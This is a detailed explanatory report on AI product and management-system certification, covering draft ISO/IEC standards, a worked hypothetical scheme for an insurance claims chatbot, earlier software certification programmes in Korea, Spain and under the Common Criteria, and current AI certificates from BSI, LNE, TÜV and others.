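The 2024 draft of ISO/IEC 42007 uses the term "joint certification" for a scheme that certifies an AI system together with the management system of the organisation behind it, based on ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC recorded four reactions from specialists:

- Supporters regard certification of both the product and the organisation as the strongest basis for trust.
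- Some think the new label would confuse the market, because many established product schemes already include an assessment of the management system.
- Some reject any reliance on management system requirements, because suppliers may aim too low, and would concentrate on the AI system.
- Others find ISO/IEC 42001 too prominent in a flexible framework, particularly given the AI Act and the European Commission's request for standards to support it.

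The drafters replied that the label was not important. In many type 5 and 6 schemes, the certifier may simply note that the supplier has a management system certificate. Under joint certification, the certifier would use the controls in the management standard when examining the product. For example, it would check whether version 3.2 of the chatbot went through the supplier's procedure for approving new versions. On the point about European law, the drafters noted that the guidance also has to work in countries with no AI regulation, where the first schemes will probably be voluntary.

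The critics of the label have a good case, because the draft of ISO/IEC 17067 already allows one scheme to cover several objects, each with its own requirements and methods. In one of ISO/IEC's examples, a scheme for boat docks certifies the docking service, while the operator audits its own quality management system and issues a declaration about it. In another, an independent body certifies a company's environmental management system, while the company itself declares how much recycled material its product contains.

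That second arrangement would be risky for chatbots. A supplier could truthfully advertise that it holds a certificate under the scheme even though no independent body had assessed any of the chatbot's answers. Any scheme that covers both objects should therefore issue a separate statement for each.

The objection to management system requirements is convincing if they replace a product test, but much weaker if they supplement one. A supplier with tidy records and a chatbot that gets 10 per cent of claims wrong should fail. So should a supplier whose chatbot passes the test but who keeps no record of changes, because the next version might be far worse. According to DAkkS, Kuch manages the ISO/IEC 42007 project, so her view that opaque models need indirect assessment may influence how the final text treats management systems.

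### Certificates, marks and complaints

An annex to the 2024 draft lists what a certificate can contain. The list includes the exact AI system, its intended and excluded uses, the requirements and their publication dates, the certifier and its accreditation status, the expiry date, and the deadline for the next assessment. It does not include measured results. An insurer comparing two certified chatbots would want the error rates, the number of test answers used to calculate them, and the number of attempts, so the scheme owner should add these to the certificate.

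A mark is a logo that shows a product is certified. In ISO/IEC's table of scheme types, a supplier can use a mark only if the scheme includes surveillance or certifies a whole batch, so a type 1a certificate doesn't come with a mark. The owner or certifier should control the mark through a legally enforceable agreement, which can also cover what the supplier must do once the certificate is no longer valid. The mark on the chatbot could link to the certifier's directory, where a customer could see that the certificate covers home insurance but not her travel policy.

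In these standards, an appeal is a supplier's request that the certifier reconsider its decision about the supplier's product. A complaint can come from anyone and concerns the activities of the certifier or accreditation body. Both go to the body concerned first and can then go to the scheme owner.

A customer who received a wrong ruling from the chatbot therefore can't appeal against its certificate. She could complain that the certifier had ignored warnings about the chatbot, but she is more likely to complain to her insurer about the ruling. The scheme should require the insurer and supplier to pass complaints about wrong rulings to the certifier, since they are free evidence of errors in live use.

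### Updates

The 2024 draft has a heading for patches and updates but no guidance under it. The ISO/IEC drafters wrote "Not sure how to tackle this" and suggested it was a matter of degree. They asked how far a supplier could change a system before it needed a new assessment, and whether a certificate might stay valid indefinitely unless the system's properties got worse. The draft of ISO/IEC 17067 leaves each scheme to decide how much change to permit.

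The chatbot scheme could base its rule on which part of the system changes. A rule that applies only to "significant" changes would be easier to write, but it would give the supplier a reason to call every change insignificant.

Some changes need less than a full test. Suppose the supplier edits its instructions to the language model. The laboratory runs the new version on the 2,546 claims from the original test and uses software to compare the answers. The ruling, the amount and the cited clause stay the same in all but 60 cases. Two lawyers then mark only those 60 answers, which takes about 10 hours of work instead of 424. If the old version made 12 errors, and the new one corrects four of them but adds six, the total is 14 and the chatbot still passes, because the limit is 17.

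This shortcut works only while the supplier hasn't seen the claims. The lawyers should also read a sample of the unchanged rulings, because an explanation can become misleading even if the ruling stays the same. The laboratory also needs a fresh set of claims from time to time, since a supplier that keeps only the versions that pass will gradually fit its chatbot to the old set.

### Surveillance

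ISO/IEC advises scheme owners to choose enough surveillance to counteract any incentive to stop meeting the requirements, but avoid checks that add cost without useful assurance. The choice depends on the nature of the product, the likelihood and consequences of failure, and the supplier's record. The scheme should specify the checks, who does them, and where, when, how and how often they do them.

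A calculation for the chatbot shows why frequent testing matters. Suppose its error rate rises from 0.5 to 3 per cent because the company that runs the language model changed it without notice. With one test a year, the change would go unnoticed for six months on average. If lawyers instead mark 100 randomly chosen live answers every week, and three or more errors trigger an investigation, they have a 58 per cent chance of catching the change in any one week and 93 per cent within three weeks. While the error rate stays at 0.5 per cent, the rule causes a false alarm in about 1.4 per cent of weeks, or less than once a year.

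The weekly check takes about 17 hours of lawyers' time, or nearly 900 hours a year, which is more than twice what the original test took. An owner who finds this too much could check every month and accept that problems will last longer. Weekly checks can't replace the original test, because 100 answers are far too few to show that the error rate is below 1 per cent.

The scheme needs rules that determine how serious a problem found during surveillance is, how quickly the supplier must correct it, and when the certifier suspends or withdraws the certificate. It should also cover what customers and insurers will learn about the problem.

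### Ending a scheme

A scheme can close, for example because its owner runs out of money or a law makes it unnecessary. According to ISO/IEC, before closing a scheme the owner should consider the original need for it, the views of those affected, its contracts, the certificates still in force, and how to inform the public. Owners should also have the money to run the scheme and insurance or reserves to cover their liabilities.

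The insurer mainly needs to know what happens to a certificate with ten months left if the owner closes the scheme. If the weekly checks stop, the certificate may still look valid although nobody is monitoring the chatbot. The scheme should therefore make certificates expire when surveillance ends.

### A one-page scheme for the chatbot

The following scheme is hypothetical. It uses the test from the previous section and adds a looser limit for claims with spelling mistakes.

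| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Owner | An association in which insurers and consumer groups have equal votes |
| Object | The complete chatbot at a named insurer: software, language model, instructions, search software and policy database, each with its version |
| Intended use | Answers to private customers about home insurance, in German; no other policies or languages |
| Product requirements | Fewer than 1% wrong answers to ordinary claims and fewer than 3% to misspelled ones; every rejection names the policy clause; customers can always reach an employee |
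| Supplier requirements | Records of every change and complaint; a fixed version of the language model; ability to stop the chatbot within 15 minutes |
| Test | 2,546 ordinary and 850 misspelled claims, randomly drawn and new to the supplier; up to 17 errors in each set; two insurance lawyers mark each answer and a third settles disagreements |
| Assessors | An accredited laboratory and an accredited certifier; nobody who took part in the test makes the decision |
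| Certificate | Valid for one year; gives all versions, excluded uses, error rates for wrongful rejections and wrongful promises, and the number of attempts |
| Mark | Appears only beside the chatbot and links to the public directory; the supplier removes it within a day of suspension |
| Surveillance | 100 live answers a week; three errors trigger an investigation; yearly audit of the supplier's records |
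| Small changes | The supplier records changes to colours and layout |
| Medium changes | Comparison test before any change to instructions, search software or policy texts |
| Large changes | Full test and new certificate for a new language model, language or type of policy |
| Emergencies | The supplier may repair a dangerous fault at once; the directory shows "changed, not yet reassessed" until the certifier decides |
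| Complaints and appeals | To the certifier first, then to the association |
| Closure | Six months' notice; certificates expire when surveillance ends |

Without the rule for emergencies, any unapproved change would end the certificate, and a supplier might leave a security hole open for weeks to keep it.

### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose the company that provides the language model announces in January that it will switch the model off at the end of April. The supplier builds version 4.0 of its chatbot on a newer model and informs the certifier. The supplier's tests suggest that version 4.0 is better, but the certificate for version 3.2 does not transfer to it.

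The certifier can reuse its audit of the supplier's records, and its check of the button for reaching an employee if that software hasn't changed. The laboratory has to repeat the full test with new claims, because the old results came from a different model. Marking the 3,396 answers takes about 566 hours of lawyers' time, which is seven weeks for two lawyers or less than two weeks for eight. Customers continue to use version 3.2 in the meantime.

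If version 4.0 passes, the certifier issues a new certificate and the supplier can switch over. If it makes 31 errors on the ordinary claims, it fails, and the supplier has until the end of April to improve it and register another attempt. After that, the insurer can either run a chatbot without a certificate or send customers to its employees. The insurer and the supplier should agree in advance which it will do and who pays for the extra staff.

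A supplier that wants to replace its model every week could not do so under this scheme. It would have to either keep each certified version in service for months or offer the insurer only a certificate for its management system.

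## How did ordinary software get from quality models to certificates?

Certifiers have assessed ordinary software for decades. Korea and Spain certify its general quality using ISO/IEC quality models. Security certification is older, and more than 30 countries now recognise certificates issued under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT security.

### Korea's Good Software mark

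The Korean government introduced the Good Software mark to help small firms whose products were good but unknown. According to *GS인증(SW 품질인증)과 (공공기관)우선구매제도*, an article by 신, the head of the mark's testing team, about 98 per cent of the country's software companies were small or new. Private companies had decided against offering this kind of testing because the start-up costs were high and the market was too small.

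Korea's information ministry published its criteria in October 2000. 김's *TTA S/W 품질 시험/인증 서비스 현황* reports that certification began in 2001 under the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), after a two-month trial. ISO and IEC had published the underlying quality model, ISO/IEC 9126, in 1991, ten years before the first Korean certificate. 김 also lists programmes in Germany, Denmark and France, so Korea was not the first country to certify software.

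TTA's model had seven categories. Six came from ISO/IEC 9126, the predecessor of ISO/IEC 25010: functionality, reliability, usability, efficiency, maintainability and portability. The seventh covered labelling and safety. TTA divided these categories into 29 sub-characteristics and 89 items to check. It used between 200 and about 10,000 test cases, depending on the type of software. Testers examined the manual and product description as well as the program.

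The work took two to eight weeks. According to 신, foreign laboratories delivered a report after the first round of tests. TTA instead let suppliers fix the defects and try again, for four rounds on average and twelve at most. A committee then decided whether to award the mark. 신 gives no limits for the 89 items or formula for combining them, so a reader can't tell how many defects a certified product may still have.

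By late November 2005, TTA had issued 238 certificates, 120 of them that year, and had carried out 727 tests. These figures don't show what share of products failed, because some products may still have been in testing and 신 doesn't explain whether a product that came back for retesting was counted again.

Much of the demand probably came from the state. Under rules from 2005, the ministry could ask any of 3,075 public bodies to give priority to certified products from small firms. Some authorities went further and required the mark, as the construction ministry did for mapping software. In 2021, after companies complained about delays, the government increased the number of certifying bodies from two to five, according to Cha's *Ministry of Science and ICT Adds 3 'Good Software' Certification Bodies*.

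The mark now has nine criteria and uses newer standards, including ISO/IEC 25023 (Asia Economy, *Exem, 'exemONE' Obtains GS Certification Grade 1*). XGEN, a platform for AI agents, received Grade 1, the highest grade, in July 2026 (Park, 2026, *Plateer Co., Ltd. Earns GS Certification Grade 1*). The mark's criteria are for software in general, so the grade is not in itself evidence that agents on the platform make good decisions.

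### Spain's certificates for single characteristics

The Spanish scheme grew out of a university research group, which began building a testing laboratory, AQC Lab, in 2009. In 2012 it became the first laboratory accredited by ENAC, the Spanish accreditation body, to test software quality under the ISO/IEC 25000 family (SQuaRE). The certification body AENOR issued the first three certificates on 25 September 2013, according to *First products certified to ISO/IEC 25000*. ISO/IEC 25010 was then two years old, but the laboratory's founders had spent much longer on the research. *Connecting Research and Practice for Software Product Quality Evaluation and Certification* (Verdugo, Oviedo and colleagues, 2024) describes the laboratory's path as a 25-year journey.

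The standards contained no certification process, so AENOR wrote its own rules. They also set no limits for judging measurements. *Certificación de la Mantenibilidad del Producto Software* (Rodríguez, Pedreira and Fernández, 2015) gives the example of a program in which 4 per cent of the code is duplicated, which the standards don't classify as good or bad. The laboratory developed its quality model in a research project that ran from 2009 to 2012, according to Rodríguez and Piattini's *Software Product Quality Evaluation Using ISO/IEC 25000*. ISO and IEC published their own measures for ISO/IEC 25010 only in 2016, three years after the first certificates.

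All three certificates were for maintainability, which is how easily programmers can correct and change a product. The laboratory measures properties of the source code, combines the results into ratings for sub-characteristics such as modularity, and combines those ratings into an overall level. AENOR requires at least level 3.

One of the first products evaluated was a platform for selling digital books and other content, made by Enxenio, a company with about 20 employees. It reached only level 2. The laboratory's report identified weaknesses down to individual lines of code, and Enxenio spent 80 hours correcting them. The product reached level 4 in its second evaluation. The two evaluations took the laboratory 70 hours in total. AENOR then spent a day at the company, checking that it had the staff and equipment to keep the product maintainable, and issued the certificate.

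The laboratory also tests functional suitability, or whether the software does what it should. For this it starts from the individual product's requirements, as *Experiences with requirements in an accredited laboratory for software and data quality* (Verdugo, Oviedo Lama and colleagues, 2025) explains. The first product with a functional suitability certificate, BitRRHH 1.0, scored 5 out of 5, according to *First ISO/IEC 25000 certificate on Functional Suitability*. The scores are a poor basis for comparing products, because one with more ambitious requirements could score 4 and still be more useful.

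Each certificate covers one characteristic of one version. The University of Cádiz has two for version 4.4.4 of the same program, one for functional suitability and one for maintainability. The first (AENOR, 2024) is valid for three years. The second, AENOR's *Certificado de Conformidad* (2024), is valid only with the laboratory's report. That condition is sensible, because the certificate names ISO/IEC 25000 as the standard the product conforms to, and that standard does not give the limits the product had to meet.

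AENOR is less careful in its advertising. Its page for potential customers, *ISO 25000*, mentions the same two characteristics but lists the necessary level of software security among the benefits of certification. ISO/IEC 25010 doesn't include security in either characteristic.

By 2024, about 30 software products had received certificates, far fewer than TTA issued in its first five years. Spanish suppliers probably had less to gain from certification. *Spanish public administration values the quality of the software product* reports that the Madrid health service gave certified suppliers 7 of the 40 technical points in a hospital tender, but that is a much weaker incentive than a legal duty to have the mark.

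### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

Security evaluation began with governments that needed to protect their own secrets. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria that became known as the Orange Book. Its classes ranged from D, for minimal protection, to A1, for systems with a formally verified design. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom then wrote joint criteria, and Canada wrote its own. A supplier selling to several governments could therefore need several evaluations of the same product.

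To avoid this, the governments merged their criteria into the Common Criteria. The first version appeared in 1996, and ISO and IEC adopted a later one as ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999, 16 years after the Orange Book. The standard relies on three terms:

- The target of evaluation is exactly what the evaluators examine. For example, a record in sec-certs, a collection of data on security certificates, describes a system for reading company email on phones. It lists two apps and four servers, each with its own version number.
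- A protection profile is a reusable set of security requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls. Buyers can demand that every firewall meet the same profile, which makes certificates easier to compare.
- The assurance level, from 1 to 7, describes how thoroughly the evaluators examine the product. At level 1 they mostly test it against its documentation. At level 4, which the email system reached, they also study its design and source code, and level 7 requires mathematical methods.

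A higher assurance level means that the evidence for the supplier's claims is stronger, not that the product has more security functions. So a product with few claims can reach a higher level than one with many.

Licensed laboratories do the evaluations, and a national certification body reviews their work. In 1998, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to recognise one another's certificates, and other countries joined later. The members originally accepted certificates up to level 4. Since 2014 they have generally accepted them only up to level 2, unless the evaluation follows a protection profile that members developed together.

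The European Union's own scheme, EUCC, is based on the Common Criteria. The European Commission adopted it in January 2024, and it has applied since February 2025. EUCC replaces national schemes with common rules and has two levels, "substantial" and "high". Certificates normally last no more than five years, and suppliers must address vulnerabilities that emerge during that time.

### Complaints about security evaluation

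Suppliers have long complained that evaluations are slow and expensive. An evaluation at level 4 could take a year or more and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and by the end the supplier had often released a newer version. The schemes partly solve this by letting suppliers extend a certificate to a new version if they can show that the changes are minor. Protection profiles with prescribed tests also make evaluations faster, but someone first has to write a profile for each type of product.

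Critics also object that evaluators spend too much time on paperwork, some of which suppliers write only for the evaluation. Defenders reply that evaluators need to understand a design to find flaws that ordinary tests would miss, and that evaluators also try to break into the product. Design documents do help an evaluator decide where to attack, but a document written after the product was finished may describe the intended design more accurately than the product itself.

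Buyers can also misunderstand what a certificate covers. Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002, and Microsoft kept publishing fixes for serious security holes. These facts are compatible because the protection profile assumed that users were not hostile and that administrators managed the system well, which was not true of many computers connected to the internet.

### Was certified software better?

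There is some evidence that products improved during the certification process, but very little that certified products are better than similar uncertified ones.

In Korea, TTA's repeated rounds of testing let suppliers repair defects before certification, so the certified version of a product probably had fewer defects than the one first submitted. 김 also reports that certified companies credited the process with better products and higher sales. But these companies had chosen to apply and passed, and 김 gives no figures for them or for companies without the mark.

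Rodríguez and colleagues give more specific figures for Spain. They report that companies in the pilot had up to 75 per cent fewer faults to correct, up to 40 per cent smaller products and up to 30 per cent shorter maintenance times. These are the best results, not typical ones. The companies supplied the figures themselves, and all three authors had an interest in the scheme: one directed the laboratory, one was a partner in Enxenio and one managed IT certification at AENOR.

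Enxenio's rise from level 2 to level 4 is better documented, but the company had received a detailed list of what the laboratory would measure again, so the rise shows that it corrected those things. Finding out whether the product then became cheaper to maintain would require recording the cost of comparable changes before and after, preferably for uncertified products too.

Rodríguez and Piattini similarly criticize certificates for development processes because there is little evidence that these lead to good software. That was one of their reasons for testing products directly. A direct test provides better evidence about the product, but it doesn't prove that certification is beneficial.

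The US Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that the American security evaluation programme lacked measures of its effectiveness. In 2017, researchers showed that attackers could work out secret keys generated by Infineon chips certified at high assurance levels, and Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on hundreds of thousands of identity cards. Even a thorough evaluation can miss a serious flaw, but evaluation may still be useful, since uncertified chips might have been worse.

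### What was in place before the first certificates

All three programmes had something in place for every link in the chain before they issued certificates, without waiting for international standards to provide it.

| Link | Good Software | Spanish scheme | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms and characteristics | ISO/IEC 9126 and a category for labelling and safety | ISO/IEC 25010 | Shared catalogue of security requirements |
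| Measurement | TTA's 89 items and its test cases | The laboratory's own measures | Shared evaluation method |
| Requirements and limits | The ministry's criteria | Level 3, using the laboratory's thresholds | Protection profile or the supplier's stated claims |
| Scheme | National law and regulations | AENOR's internal rules | National schemes |
| Who checks | TTA | Accredited laboratory and AENOR | Licensed laboratories and national certification bodies |

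The Spanish example is the most encouraging for anyone who wants to certify AI soon, because one laboratory developed the missing measurements and thresholds within a few years. But the laboratory set those thresholds itself, so a second laboratory with different ones could give the same program a different level, even though both certificates would refer to ISO/IEC 25000.

Practical experience can also improve the standards. TTA has collected proposals from Korean testing organisations for revising ISO/IEC 25023, according to Asia Economy's *Korean Software Testing Experience and Know-How Reflected in International Standards*.

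### What does not carry over to AI

Some AI certification programmes already build on these methods. *Trends of Artificial Intelligence Product Certification Programs* (Shin, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) describes a Korean programme that adds measures of a model's accuracy to an ordinary software test. But the older schemes depend on two conditions that AI products often don't meet.

First, testers can write down the expected results in advance. Payroll software has only one correct figure for each employee, whereas lawyers or another model have to grade a chatbot's replies.

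This also makes TTA's repeated rounds less suitable for AI. When a programmer corrects the formula for overtime, the correction normally applies to every employee, and the tester can rerun the old test cases to check that nothing else has changed. If a supplier retrains a chatbot on the 20 claims it got wrong, the chatbot may learn those 20 answers and remain just as unreliable on similar claims. A perfect score after twelve rounds with the same claims would therefore be very weak evidence that the chatbot is reliable on others.

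The Spanish test for maintainability measures source code, but much of a chatbot's behaviour depends on the numerical weights of its language model. The code around the model could be easy to change even if nobody knew how to stop the model from misreading a particular clause.

The second condition is that the certified version stays fixed. This was already hard for ordinary software. In 2022, CaixaBank's mobile banking app received certificates for version 5.31 on iPhones and 5.31.1 on Android phones, and customers probably moved to newer versions long before three years had passed. CaixaBank at least decides when to change its own code, but a supplier that rents its language model doesn't always control when the model changes.

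## What do today's AI certificates attest?

By late 2026, a supplier of AI products could choose from many certificates and independent tests. Most of the certificates cover how the supplier works or manages risks, and most schemes set no limit of their own on how often a product may be wrong.

The table compares eight schemes. The British standards body BSI runs four of them. *BSI推AI驗證方案 涵蓋生物辨識、大型語言模型及風險管理* (何, 2026) describes the three it launched in October 2026, and the fourth is an older service called AI Performance. LNE, the French national laboratory for measurement and testing, presents its scheme in *Certification of processes for AI*. A5 is a draft audit framework from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which is also abbreviated BSI. The security consultancy usd summarises the draft in *A5* (2026). *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse,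 2026) reports on a joint programme that the TÜV testing companies will start in 2027.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Requirements | Method | Limit on the product's errors | What the client receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Audit | None | Certificate |
| LNE | How a supplier develops and maintains AI | LNE's own standard | Audit | None | Certificate |
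| BSI, biometrics | A high-risk biometric system and the supplier's quality management | EU AI Act | Review of documents, performance and data | No figure in the Act | EU certificate |
| BSI, risk management | How a supplier manages one product's risks | NIST's risk framework and ISO/IEC 23894 | Assessment of the supplier's controls | None | Certificate, report and mark |
| BSI, language models | A finished application, such as a chatbot | Measurable criteria, such as correct answers | Testing | None announced | Report |
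| BSI, AI Performance | A supplier's claims about its product | The claims themselves | Testing | Whatever the supplier claims | Confirmation letter |
| A5 (draft) | An AI system and the controls around it | General criteria for trustworthy AI | Audit | None for particular products | Auditor's report |
| TÜV AI Assurance (from 2027) | One AI system | TÜV's criteria, not yet final in November 2026 | Documents, site visits and tests | Depends on the final criteria | Certificate |

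Unlike test reports, AI certificates are valid for a limited period. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates normally last three years, with an audit every year, and LNE's certificates follow the same cycle. Under the AI Act, a certificate for a high-risk biometric system lasts up to four years before the supplier has to renew it.

Certifiers generally confirm who holds a certificate but keep their audit reports confidential, so a buyer has to ask the supplier for the report. Even the requirements may be hard to get. Anyone can download LNE's standard, but *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) had to rule out testing a catalogue from TÜV Austria and the university in Linz because its owners had published only a summary. Those two organisations and a software research centre now run a joint venture that certifies AI systems under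 a scheme called TRUSTED AI, according to the APA-OTS press release *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026).

### Certificates for organisations and processes

ISO/IEC 42001 lists controls that an organisation should consider, but the organisation can leave some out if it justifies the decision. It also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. A supplier could therefore hold a certificate that covers its medical software but not the team that builds its insurance chatbot. An insurer can read the scope on the certificate to check whether that team is included.

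ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general requirements for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those that audit AI management systems. The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), came out in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, so the earliest certificates relied on the general requirements. BSI became the first body that UKAS, the British accreditation body, accredited for this work in January 2026, according to BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026). UKAS assessed BSI's technical capability during and after a pilot programme.

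LNE's certificate is closer to the product because it covers how a supplier designs, develops, evaluates and maintains functions that use machine learning. LNE started work on it in 2020 with a group of developers, evaluators and users, then asked the public for comments. For a claims chatbot, an LNE auditor would look at whether the supplier had defined a test procedure and metrics and had checked the chatbot against its specifications before release.

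The supplier writes those specifications together with its customers. LNE explains that its standard is not meant to set requirements for the AI functions themselves, because those requirements depend on how the AI is used. A supplier can therefore obtain the certificate even if its specifications are lenient.

### How a process certificate comes to sound like a product certificate

On the same page, LNE tells buyers that certification can give them confidence in the performance of the systems they buy, and tells developers that it can "guarantee the performance of their algorithms or systems". An audit of processes makes good performance more likely but cannot guarantee it.

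LNE certifies processes, but one client quoted on the page describes its certificate as if it covered a product. A manager at Colas, a road construction company, says in French that certifying "our solution Infracare" reassured potential customers. A customer who reads this could reasonably believe that LNE had measured how well Infracare works. Two managers at the bank Crédit Agricole describe their certificate more accurately, as one for their project method.

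Descriptions of ISO/IEC 42001 have the same problem. Auditors who apply the standard don't test the systems themselves, but BMTA presents it as a framework for "ensuring systems are safe, transparent, and aligned with recognised principles".

News reports can add to the confusion by listing different certificates together. Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body*, about a company that sells face recognition, mentions a BSI mark for the technology's performance, an ISO 27001 certificate for information security and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It concludes that together they align the company with laws such as the AI Act. Only the BSI mark involved tests of how well the product recognises faces. The article also calls the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate an "accreditation", which is the term for the approval of certifiers.

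In slides for its *AI governance and assurance webinar* (2026), BSI contrasts ISO/IEC 42001, which applies to a whole organisation, with the draft European standard prEN 18286, which it calls a "product-focused quality management system". The draft ties the supplier's procedures to particular products and to the duties in the AI Act, but it is still a management standard. The term "product-focused" may add to the confusion by leading buyers to expect test results.

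### BSI's certificates for biometrics and risk management

BSI's biometric service covers systems that EU law classes as high-risk. According to BSI, these include systems that infer emotions or sort people by physical or behavioural attributes, but not systems that only verify a claimed identity. BSI examines the technical documents, the supplier's quality management, and the model's performance and data, following a procedure in the AI Act. If the result is positive, the supplier receives an EU certificate for its technical documentation.

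This is the only one of BSI's three new services whose requirements come from a law. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, so the assessor has to judge what is appropriate for each system. The EU has postponed the deadline for these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so suppliers have time to wait for better guidance.

The risk management service is for products for which the law doesn't require an outside assessment. BSI's *AI Risk Management Assessment* describes it as an evaluation of how effectively a supplier identifies, controls and manages the risks of a specific product, model or module. It uses two guidance documents, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894.

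Certifying one product is better than certifying a whole company, because the assessor has to consider what that product could do wrong. An assessor of the claims chatbot would probably ask how the supplier finds wrong rulings and who can switch the chatbot off. But neither document sets a tolerable error rate, so if the supplier knowingly accepts a high one, BSI's assessors must decide whether to refuse the certificate. Successful clients also receive a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust, and a buyer would learn more from the report than from the mark.

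### When the supplier sets its own pass mark

According to BSI's *AI Performance*, the service of that name tests AI systems to verify that they meet the manufacturer's claims about performance, bias and robustness, using metrics from international standards. This helps buyers who suspect that a supplier is exaggerating.

The result is a poor guide to which product is better. Suppose one supplier says its chatbot decides 90 per cent of claims correctly, and the laboratory measures 91 per cent. Another supplier says 99 per cent, and the laboratory measures 98. The laboratory confirms only the first figure, although the second chatbot makes less than a quarter as many errors. A buyer therefore needs to see the figure each supplier gave, as well as whether it was confirmed.

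Biometric Update first reports that Corsight's technology "met defined benchmarks" and later that BSI verified the company's own performance claims, which could be a very different achievement. The article gives no error rates, overall or for different groups of people, so readers can't tell how demanding the claims were.

BSI's labels also don't reliably show which services lead to a certificate. Its overview page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, puts "Get Certified" above AI Performance, but according to the brochure *AI Performance* (2025), that service results in a "BSI Confirmation Letter". The risk management service is labelled "Assessment" but does lead to a certificate. The service for biometric systems has the same label and can lead to a certificate under EU law.

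### Ethics marks, Korean tests and the TÜV programme

*IEEE CertifAIEd*, the IEEE Standards Association's programme for ethical AI, covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. All four matter for a claims chatbot, but a chatbot could do well in each and still give wrong rulings. It could explain its limits, keep good records and protect personal data, and still make frequent errors, as long as they were equally frequent for every group of customers. IEEE also offers a professional certificate under the same name, so "CertifAIEd" in a supplier's brochure could refer to an employee's certificate rather than the product's.

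The Norwegian testing company Nemko issues an *AI Trust Mark* based on nine criteria, most of which repeat the AI Act's headings for high-risk systems. One criterion combines accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, while the other eight concern matters such as record-keeping, human oversight and quality management. The assessment examines the processes behind the product, so the mark is much like a management certificate even though it appears on a product.

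Korea has gone further in testing products. The programme that Shin and colleagues described tests the software and measures the model's accuracy. It suits a claims chatbot better than a process audit does, because an assessor could find both a broken button and a high rate of wrong rulings.

The TÜV companies will sell three certificates. AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety for systems outside the high-risk category. For AI Risk Coverage, assessors use documents and site visits to check how a supplier limits the risks of a particular use. AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties, such as how the system handles unexpected inputs. A software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and a provider of AI for nursing care took part in the pilot.

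Separate names are better than a single "TÜV-certified" label if suppliers use them, but buyers can't easily tell from the names that only AI Assurance adds tests of the system's properties. Hesse cites a TÜV survey of 1,009 people in which 73 per cent considered voluntary certificates from independent bodies important. Only 6 per cent trusted manufacturers most to test the safety of AI, while 55 per cent trusted independent testing organisations most. The TÜV companies profit from that trust, and the survey doesn't show whether respondents could tell the three certificates apart.

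### Reports without a certificate

A test report can be more useful than a certificate because it can show how a product performed, not only that it passed. BSI's new *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* gives the client such a report, covering the application's strengths and what needs improvement. BSI promises tests against "defined, measurable criteria" but announces no pass mark. According to 何, the criteria include correct answers, factual consistency, relevance, toxic language and the quality of summaries.

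BSI tests the finished application, including the client's data, instructions and safeguards, which is what the insurer needs. But the insurer would have to decide for itself whether the results were good enough. To compare two chatbots, it would also have to make sure BSI used the same claims to test both.

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation piloted independent testing of 17 generative AI applications from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve were for internal users and five for external ones. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) found that deciding what to test was itself difficult. Most of the organisations using the applications were interested in accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules for their use, and harmful content. The testers rarely used ready-made benchmark data, which makes it hard to compare scores between applications.

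Germany's AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5) would produce something between a test report and a certificate. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) accepted comments on the draft until 31 August 2026. The first part of A5 is a baseline module for all technologies and uses, so it can't contain an error limit for a specific use such as insurance chatbots. The audit method follows C5, the BSI's framework for cloud security, and ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use to audit matters other than financial statements.

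Under C5, an auditor examines a provider's controls and reports an overall opinion and any exceptions, so customers can decide which exceptions matter to them. If A5 reports follow this model, an insurer could learn, for example, that a supplier had failed to test two of its last ten updates, which a certificate would normally leave out. The report would still mainly describe controls. The Federal Office for Information Security already has some experience with AI, since its *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* adds criteria to C5 on subjects such as robustness, data quality and bias.

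### An attempt to certify a system from its documents

Few researchers have published a full account of trying to certify an AI system. Autischer and colleagues in Graz, Austria, did so for part of RIOT, an art installation shown in New York in 2018. Visitors watch a film about a riot while a webcam records their faces. A program called EmoPy estimates their emotions, and the result determines how the film continues. The researchers chose it because the code was public and fairly well documented, and because the AI Act can apply to emotion recognition.

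They used the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. It is a detailed questionnaire about six aspects of an AI system: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessment has four main steps:

1. Describe the system, its boundaries and its life cycle.
2. Rate the possible harm for each of the six aspects, to find out which need a closer look.
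3. For each of those, set objectives and criteria, and examine what the developers have done to meet them.
4. Consider conflicts between the aspects and reach a decision.

The researchers rated the risk as medium for reliability, fairness, data protection, and autonomy and control, and as low for transparency and for safety and security. To limit the work, they examined only reliability and fairness. Even a positive result would therefore not have covered the other two medium-risk aspects.

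Much of the evidence was missing. The researchers collected code, articles, videos and a TED talk, and treated all of it as the system's documentation. They couldn't find out which trained model the installation used or which emotions its developers had trained it to recognise, so they assumed the installation used EmoPy's standard model and recognised anger, fear, calm and surprise. The former lead developer answered questions, but no team was left to write missing documents or repair faults, as a supplier normally would during certification.

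The system did not pass. For reliability, the researchers judged that it worked well enough for its purpose but needed robustness tests and better documentation. For fairness, the developers had not defined which groups to compare or how, and the researchers saw no prospect of certification without major improvements.

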